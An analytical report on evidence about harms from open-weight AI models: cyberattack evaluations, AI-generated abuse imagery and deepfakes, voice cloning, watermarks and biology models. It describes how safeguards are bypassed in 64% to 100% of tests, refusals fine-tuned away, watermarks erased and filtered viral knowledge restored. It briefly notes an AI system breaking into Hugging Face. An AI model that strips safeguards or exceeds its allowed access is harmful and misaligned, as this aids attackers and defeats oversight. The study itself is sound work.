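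Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on a broader task, a set of 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route through a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trails the leading models. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, about eight months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

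The safeguards did little to stop this. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Baptista and Chen list three protections that Z.ai had described. The model's training to reject malicious tasks comes with the downloaded weights, but the screening of risky requests and the monitoring of the model's work do not.

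It is fair to criticize Z.ai for the weak safeguards, but attackers could have fine-tuned away stronger refusals too. Better training would therefore not have answered the main objection to publishing the weights.

### Four to seven months behind

Security teams that can use the best closed models get some warning of what everyone will soon be able to download. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured that warning period at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

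One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while the hardest eight required at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

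The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

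| Test | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, new networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 |

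The October figure comes from Barry, and the last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI concludes that the delay has broadly held since July, while open models have become much better at hacking. Defenders therefore get about as much warning as before, but the attackers they face are far more capable. In July the best open model matched closed models that came before the large jump AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December an open model had made that jump too, although neither it nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

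Open models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek, though it is the weakest of the four at this task.

All these networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. In the July tests, nobody was watching the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably slightly understate what they can do.

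### From a published fix to an attack on Firefox

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the patch gap, the time between when a security fix becomes public and when every user has it. Firefox is open source, so during that time anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take rare skill.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. In one case, an attacker could copy files from a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a website.

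This result is better evidence than a benchmark score that GLM-5.3 could help criminals, because the exploits worked on software that people were using. However, Epoch AI didn't attack anyone, and a criminal would still have to lure people to the website and avoid detection. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* also lists these steps, but says that a shortage of experts has historically limited exploit building the most. In Anthropic's trial, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish, so keeping source code secret gives limited protection.

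Firefox's developers can respond by shipping updates faster or by keeping security fixes out of the public code until the update is ready. Neither measure protects a hospital scanner or a factory controller that nobody has updated for years.

### Lambert's prediction and the October flaws

In early October, 39 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. In his view, opponents of open release had made a falsifiable prediction that current open models would cripple important computer systems, and that prediction was on course to fail.

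Some opponents replied that they had never predicted a disaster. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reviewed statements from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe", which is much easier to defend. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another warning about open models with near-frontier hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

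GLM-5.3 isn't a clean test of Lambert's claim about April, because Z.ai published its weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that time, defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations. A quiet September might therefore show that the delay worked, as supporters of staged release would predict.

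How much the delay helped depends on how many of those flaws were fixed and how many users installed the fixes before GLM-5.3 came out.

A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people online called "Black October". It included PHP2Shell, in the programming language PHP, and a disclosure at GitLab, where programmers store and test their code. Lambert said reported hacks rose as well, and his best guess was that more people and resources were going into repairs. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were strained, and took this as a sign that the system was working. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert gave this less weight because hackers have been robbing that industry for years.

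On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his prediction but was nervous about it, and he gave more credit to those who had warned of a new period of instability. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry makes software. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and he had seen only the first.

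The October flaws suggest that AI has made it easier to find serious mistakes in important software. They are much weaker evidence about open release, because a list of flaws doesn't show whether people found them with open or closed models. Someone running GLM-5.3 on a private computer might also have found the same flaws earlier and told nobody.

Lambert also points to a chart on which the number of known flaws rises exponentially. More known flaws could mean more attacks even if attackers exploit only a small and steady share of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they exploit 1% and that the total doubles from 40,000 one year to 80,000 the next. The number of exploited flaws then doubles too:

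40,000 × 1% = 400 in the first year and 80,000 × 1% = 800 in the second.

If real attacks followed this pattern, they would fit Lambert's idea of an acceleration better than a disaster or no change. The count would still be a poor measure of harm, since an exploited flaw may affect one company or a million.

### Whether wide access favours defenders

Lambert also thinks open models help to keep attack and defence in balance. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes this argument more fully in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so he thinks the balance depends on who adopts them faster. He expects defenders to have the advantage because they are far more numerous, own far more chips and control the software under attack, which they can check with AI before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more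 to gain from AI, because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods.

He supports this by noting that criminals have had AI that writes convincing scam messages for several years, and it hasn't transformed their business. When he wrote in July, threat reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly described AI improving existing methods.

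Saxe's reasons support wide access to AI more strongly than they support publishing weights. A company can check its code with a closed model, and he wants such models widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse. He expects attackers to avoid the monitoring by using open models, which they can strip of safety training and fine-tune for attacks. His case for open weights rests mainly on the danger of depending on China. He fears that if American laboratories stop publishing strong models, much of the democratic world will run Chinese ones that can execute commands on its servers. He thinks that danger far outweighs the help that American open models would give attackers. Someone less worried about Chinese models could accept most of what he says about defenders and still want the strongest weights kept closed.

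Saxe also thinks open models can cause harm. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy of access brokers, payment services and weapons markets. He argues that no single task limits most of this economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. A gang member could supervise a team of agents as they break into a network and spread through it, without any company monitoring them. He proposes helping defenders move faster because he doesn't believe restrictions would stop the models from spreading.

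Saxe's argument is weakest on how quickly flaws can be fixed. A model may find a flaw in an hour, but somebody then has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and persuade users to install it. Large companies have staff for this, but town councils and small clinics often don't, and many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software are already overwhelmed. Having more defenders than attackers is only a limited help to an organisation with nobody to install the fix. Saxe accepts part of this, since much of his plan is to clear up old problems such as exposed login pages, outdated software and accounts without a second login check.

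Open models can help these smaller defenders. Z.ai says advanced security tools should be available to open-source developers and small teams, not only to those a closed company selects. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's experimental system. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who considers that claim overstated. One successful investigation shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but it can't show how often defenders benefit compared with attackers.

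### Attacks traced to open models

Blanco, citing Lambert, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The best-known attacks run largely by AI involved closed models. The consultancy Booz Allen's report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which the attackers used Claude, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own model. It also mentions suspected Chinese attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country, reported by mid-August, but doesn't say which model the attackers used.

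Investigators have found at least one real attack that used an open model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian military hacking group. After infecting a computer, the malware used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face's online service, to write commands for collecting documents. The hackers could easily have written these simple commands themselves, so the model added little. A month later the security company ESET found ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

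This record is biased towards closed models. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the attackers had used its service. CERT-UA could identify Qwen because the malware contained requests to it. If a gang runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines and sends out only the finished exploit, investigators usually can't tell from the exploit whether a model wrote it, or which one. The lack of attacks traced to open models is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

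The relative calm before October is better evidence against the most dramatic prediction, that open models would cripple hospitals or power grids on a new scale, because people would have noticed such attacks even without knowing which model was responsible. Adrian Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, reports that attackers were using AI for scam messages and copies of websites, but he saw no increase in attacks through flaws unknown to the software's makers. He guesses that attackers still earned plenty from flaws several years old, so they had no reason to look for new ones. If he is right, the calm depends partly on how much old software remains unrepaired. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

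### What would separate the two sides

Evidence from attackers would do much more to settle the disagreement than further benchmark results, since both sides already accept that open models can find flaws and build exploits. In 2022 someone leaked the internal chats of the ransomware gang Conti, which showed how its members divided their work and which tools they used. A similar leak today, or computers seized by the police, could show whether criminals run open models privately, what they use them for and whether they had tried closed models first. If a closed service had given them the same help, the open model would have added little.

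The attackers' level of skill would also be evidence. Saxe expects AI to add little for experts, who can already break into systems, but opponents of open release worry most about people who lack that skill. The opponents' case would be stronger if small, unskilled groups carried out a series of attacks using exploits they could not have built in 2025, especially if the groups avoided services that keep records.

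If Saxe is right, organisations should repair flaws faster, and attackers should eventually have fewer to use. A good way to check is to compare the time between a fix's release and the first attack with the time most users take to install the fix. If attacks keep arriving sooner while installation takes as long as before, attackers are gaining an advantage. The number of recorded flaws can't be used for this, because it rises whenever defenders get better at finding them.

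Researchers can't tell from timing alone which models are responsible, because strong open models came out in June, July, August and November 2026, closed models were improving throughout, and a successful break-in can go unnoticed for months. They would need to compare attacks that open models make easier with attacks that only the best closed models can carry out.

Both sides' predictions are also vague enough that each could claim to have been right. If ransomware losses rose by half over the next year, Lambert could call it the acceleration he predicted, and his opponents could call it the severe harm they warned about. They would have to agree beforehand on a measure, such as the number of days hospitals spend offline, and on how large a rise would count against open release.

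## Evidence from images, voice and video

The harm from open image models is well documented, while people still dispute whether open models have caused serious harm through hacking. Offenders use open models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent. These models can be tiny by 2026 standards. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, has 860 million parameters, according to NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being*. Kimi K3 has more than 3,000 times as many.

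### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, one of the organisations that helped LAION clean up its dataset, have legal permission to view suspected abuse material, and they judge whether each item is criminal. In 2025 they confirmed 8,029 AI-made images and videos that realistically showed child sexual abuse, according to the foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026).

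AI-generated child sexual abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, while still images fell by about a third, to 4,586. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for the two years. Subtracting the 2025 figures leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them images. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, nearly 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

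These counts depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports. The analysts can't see what offenders keep on their own computers or swap through encrypted services. They may also mistake some AI images for photographs, because sometimes they can tell that an image is synthetic only if they know the child and know that the scene never happened. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-made images were still only about 1% of the abuse images confirmed in 2025.

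A small share can still mean great harm to the children involved. Offenders have trained models on pictures of a survivor, now in her twenties, whom the charity calls Olivia. They can use these models to make new images of her indefinitely.

Some victims know the people who make the images. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Investigators linked 11 boys to making or spreading the pictures. In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving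 children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

### Models adapted to depict one person

Researchers have counted the tools for making deepfakes of adults more thoroughly than the deepfakes themselves. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share adapted image models. These had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power. Some makers said they had needed only 20 pictures of the person, and according to one tutorial, the training takes 15 minutes on a good home computer. The people tagged as celebrities included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

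Hawkins and colleagues also collected 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, all adapted from Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer model family from Black Forest Labs. They left out models with few downloads and judged from each name and description whether the model was meant to depict a real person. About 2,000 appeared to be, and 96% of those depicted women.

The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how many downloads led to sexual images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2% were tagged "nude". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to hide what a model was for. The count also misses models shared privately, and people can use one download to make any number of images.

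### Why offenders choose open models

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 take up 1.72 gigabytes, which an ordinary home computer can hold. A user who runs the model at home needs no account, so no company can see the requests or cut the user off. A LoRA file, which stores changes to the model, is smaller and easy to share. Casper and colleagues describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

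Offenders give similar reasons themselves. Internet Watch Foundation analysts saw them advise one another on some dark-web forums against using hosted tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might record their activity and trace it to them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such tools. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring deters people, though these offenders care more about anonymity than most.

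Rules aimed at the most capable models would not cover any of this. NTIA's 2024 review noted that no open image generator then had more than 10 billion parameters, and the review was mainly about much larger models.

### Grok and other hosted tools

Many people take less care to avoid being watched. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to undress women in photographs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so its estimate can't be compared with the Internet Watch Foundation's count of criminal images.

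Grok's image generator was closed, and so was the model behind the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. NTIA nevertheless concluded that open models produced most material of this kind. Closed models also differ from one another. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, users' requests and the finished images, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

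The owner of a hosted tool can also change it after a scandal, but nobody can restrict the existing copies of an open model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, although journalists found that it would still make some of the images the restrictions were meant to block.

### Cloned voices

A voice-cloning model turns a short recording into numbers that describe how the speaker sounds, then generates new speech in the same voice. A fraudster can use one to phone a parent, pretend to be their child and say they urgently need money.

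One of the best-known fakes came from a closed model. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. In 2025, Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. When Sarah Barrington and colleagues played people pairs of recordings, listeners took a commercial clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

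Nobody has good figures for how much fraud involves cloned voices. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, but that total covers every kind of impersonation, and victims rarely know whether the caller used a cloned voice, let alone which model made it. Publishing the weights of another voice model probably adds little to ordinary fraud while cheap voice-cloning services with weak consent checks are available. It would add more if those services began to check consent properly.

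People who make abuse material already avoid hosted tools. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes videos that use clones of children's voices.

### Watermarks and origin labels

An origin label is a note in a file that records the tool that made the picture and any later edits. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the tool signs the label with a secret key so that software can detect changes to the label or the picture. But a screenshot does not copy the label, and many websites remove it when someone uploads the file, so a missing label does not show how a picture was made.

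A watermark is in the picture itself. Software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that encodes a hidden message, and a detector reads the message back. Cropping or compressing the picture can damage part of the message, so the detector has to accept a near match. Suppose the message is 48 bits long and the detector asks for at least 41 correct bits. An unmarked picture has an even chance of matching each bit, so the chance of a false alarm is

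[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 1 in 3.2 million,

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 48.

A company that hosts a model can add both the label and the watermark before the picture leaves its servers. Tse and colleagues point out that someone running an open model can leave them out. Stable Diffusion's original program added its watermark after generating the picture, and users could disable either the watermark or the safety filter by removing one line of code.

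Developers can instead build the watermark into the weights. In 2023 Pierre Fernandez and colleagues retrained the part of Stable Diffusion that expands the compressed picture to full size, so that every picture it produced contained a 48-bit message. The next year Yuepeng Hu and colleagues removed the message by fine-tuning the same part, with little loss of image quality. A built-in watermark can still identify pictures made by people who don't remove it.

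Open models can also weaken the watermarks on images made by closed models. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed that adding noise to an image and having an image model redraw it can erase an invisible watermark.

A perfect watermark would still do little for most victims of fake sexual images, because these images can humiliate someone even when everyone knows they are fake. Watermarks would be more useful against fraud and political fakes. They could also help the police, who need to know whether an abuse image shows a real child in danger.

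### What open image and speech models are good for

Artists can change an open image model in ways its developer never planned. In 2023 Lvmin Zhang and colleagues added layers to Stable Diffusion that make it follow a sketch or a pose. They needed the model's weights because the new layers feed into its existing layers. Other artists say these models were built on their work without permission, and three of them sued Stability AI in January 2023.

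Blind people who use the free screen reader NVDA can add voices from Piper, a small open speech model that works offline. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recogniser on recordings of people with speech affected by Parkinson's disease, which cut its word error rate from 36.3% to 23.7%. Neither use requires copying a particular person's voice, so these examples are a weak argument for publishing a model that can copy anyone's. People losing their voice to illness do need cloning, but some companies offer it as a hosted service.

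Open weights also help researchers to detect fakes. Jonas Ricker and colleagues take a picture *x*, compress it with the encoder *E* of an open image model, expand it again with the decoder *D*, and measure how much it has changed:

error = ‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖

The encoder and decoder reproduce pictures made by this type of model almost unchanged, but alter photographs more. The method even works on pictures from Midjourney, a closed generator. It needs only the encoder and decoder weights, so a developer could support this kind of research without publishing the part that creates new pictures.

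### What filtering the training data achieved

An image model can produce images of child sexual abuse without having been trained on any, because it can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Removing known abuse images from the training data is therefore not enough to prevent this, and some developers also remove adult sexual content.

Stability AI came close to running an experiment on filtering training data. It trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on data from LAION-5B with little filtering. For version 2, in November 2022, it removed adult content from the training data. Users complained, and it appears to have dropped the filter for the next version, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the adapted models on Civitai.

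| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content filtered out | Little or none | Yes | Apparently not |
| Adapted models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for each ordinary one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The filter seems to have worked on the model itself, but the drop from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates its effect. Dividing the second row by the third gives about 76,000 ordinary models for version 1 and about 930 for version 2. So people avoided version 2 for almost everything, partly because it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. They could keep using version 1, and the figures don't show that they made fewer sexual images overall. The low use of version 2 also shows why a developer might hesitate to filter if its competitors don't.

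Fine-tuning can also teach a model what was filtered out of its training data. Kamachee and colleagues accept this but argue that it takes data and effort that many users won't have.

Filters also vary in quality. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering the data for its open Wan video models. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos that Kamachee and colleagues counted on Civitai, but this mostly reflects its popularity, since it also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos.

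### What happened when sites closed or changed their rules

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Users saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules also forbade many of them, but some stayed up for nearly five months. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai at the end of 2024, so the uploads to Hugging Face equal about 15% of that number, though others may have moved to places nobody has searched.

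Sites could also act against individual uploaders. One account had posted 975 of the celebrity models, although half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, a 2026 study of Civitai's paid requests, describes a milder measure: some requests for a real person's likeness carry a notice allowing only non-sexual, non-commercial use. Civitai doesn't explain how it decides which requests get the notice.

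Closing a site that shares finished images seems to have achieved less. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake pornography, shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other sites. For each, they built a weighted average of other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend as the deepfake section before these events. They used it to estimate what would have happened without them:

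effect in week *t* = *Y*ₜ − (*w*₁*X*₁ₜ + *w*₂*X*₂ₜ + …)

Here *Y* is the number of posts in the deepfake section, each *X* is the number in another section, and the weights *w* add up to 1.

On one site, the deepfake section received an average of 737 more posts a week than expected. That increase is more than five times the average activity on MrDeepfakes, which had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. On 4chan, a board for sexual requests received about 3,294 more posts a week than expected. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for a fake sexual image of someone.

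The closure and the vote may not have caused all of this. On the first site, the increase began in mid-March, around a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content, and 4chan had just returned from an 11-day outage. The data end in September 2025, before American platforms had to remove such images on request. But they show no sign that closing a major site reduced the total.

### Whether holding weights back would still help

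Stable Diffusion 1.5 will stay in circulation, so withholding another image model of similar ability would prevent little. Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are still useful. They compare the problem to piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find free copies. Small obstacles may matter even more for fake nudes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers. In South Korea's deepfake crisis of 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

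A better open model, or one for a new modality, may also add to the harm even when older models are already free. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, although Stable Diffusion had been available for two years. By December, 44% of new Flux LoRAs on the site were for depicting real people. The Internet Watch Foundation thinks the open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to that year's rise in abuse videos. Neither case proves that the release caused the increase, since Civitai was growing anyway and the charity's count depends on where its analysts look.

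A developer therefore has the most influence when it publishes the first capable open model of its kind, before people have built tools and communities around an unfiltered one. The first such model for still images came out in 2022, and the first for video came out no later than 2025.

Hannah Swirsky, the Internet Watch Foundation's head of policy, says companies must build tools that "cannot be abused this way" (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed*, 2026). No developer of an open model can promise that, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Developers can still filter the training data, fine-tune the model as an offender might, and publish the results. Kamachee and colleagues looked for reports of such fine-tuning tests from the developers of ten popular open video models and found none.

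## Evidence from biology, and protection built into the weights

The most direct tests of whether an open model can lack a dangerous ability have been in biology. Researchers have fine-tuned open models to be as harmful as possible. They have also left material out of training data and then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

They have done this with two kinds of model. Language models such as gpt-oss learn biology from textbooks and papers, and people worry that these models could help someone with little training do laboratory work. Sequence models learn from DNA or proteins. They can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, and some can write new sequences, but they can't explain anything. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is closely related. Sequence models would mostly help people who already have laboratory skills.

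### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They worked on the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, and used the same reinforcement learning tools that OpenAI uses to train its own models.

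They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. This did not reduce its general ability. They then trained it on specialist biology questions, with a web browser to look things up.

The comparison models were three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI ran four biology tests, which covered, among other things, practical knowledge that people rarely write down and the ability to spot mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more.

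| Compared with | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3 without refusals | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests and behind on the other three; about level on SecureBio's |
| Open models | Level with the best on two of OpenAI's tests, slightly ahead on one and clearly ahead on one; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek on SecureBio's |
| Human experts | Still behind at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures |

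OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below that level. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach it either, even after this training.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their specialist data was limited and they did not retrain the model on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

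The result quickly became dated. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High in biology in July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss. The best open models of late 2026 are well ahead of both models in general ability. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that developers would probably need new kinds of protection to keep releasing models safely.

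### What Evo 2's developers left out

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built the DNA model Evo 2 with Stanford University, Nvidia and others, and they left out part of the training data to protect the model. Evo 2 learns by predicting which of DNA's four letters comes next. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. Evo 2 can predict which mutations are likely to cause disease without being trained for that task. Its developers published the weights, code and data.

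Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe how they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. To check that the exclusion had worked, they measured the model's perplexity on the missing viruses. For a sequence of *L* letters, this is

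perplexity = exp[−(1 ÷ *L*) × Σ ln *P*(*x*ⱼ)]

where *P*(*x*ⱼ) is the probability the model gave to the letter that actually came next. A model that gave all four letters an equal chance would score 4, and one that was always certain and correct would score 1.

Evo 2 had high perplexity on the excluded viruses, and its predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When asked to write sequences for these viruses, the model produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

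The exclusion limits scientists too. Evo 2 as released can't help a vaccine designer work out which mutations a virus can tolerate. The exclusion also covers viruses that attack crops and the harmless ones that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Researchers can easily measure the model's lost accuracy, but it is much harder to estimate how much research that loss has delayed.

### Whether the gap can be refilled

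Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it on the missing viruses, whose sequences are in public databases. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) did this with the 7-billion-parameter version in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Less than an hour of training on one Nvidia H100 chip lowered the model's perplexity on close relatives of the new training viruses to the level of ordinary data. The improvement carried over much less to more distant relatives.

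Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model ranked mutations by their effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the model puts them in the same order as laboratory measurements, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. About 29 hours of training, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour, raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. They call the result modest and don't think it makes the model readily exploitable.

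Some of this information was available even without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues recorded the model's activations, *h*, and fitted a simple formula to a few thousand measured mutations:

predicted effect = *w* · *h* + *b*

The formula reached a correlation of 0.159 on mutations that they had not used to fit it. They conclude that the model already contained the knowledge despite the exclusion. This is only partly convincing, because they also tried the method on a Llama language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 52.8% better, so Llama must have scored about 0.159 ÷ 1.528 ≈ 0.10. Much of the result may therefore come from the measured examples rather than from anything Evo 2 had learned about viruses.

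The exclusion may also protect less than it seems, because people can already download ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included these viruses. ESM-2 ranks the mutations about as well as the fine-tuned Evo 2. Excluding viruses from Evo 2's training data matters more for abilities ESM-2 lacks, such as writing long stretches of DNA. Wei and colleagues did not test whether a fine-tuned Evo 2 could write working viral sequences.

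Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody can say exactly how much ability the exclusion removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without. The models used ESM-2's design and had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters.

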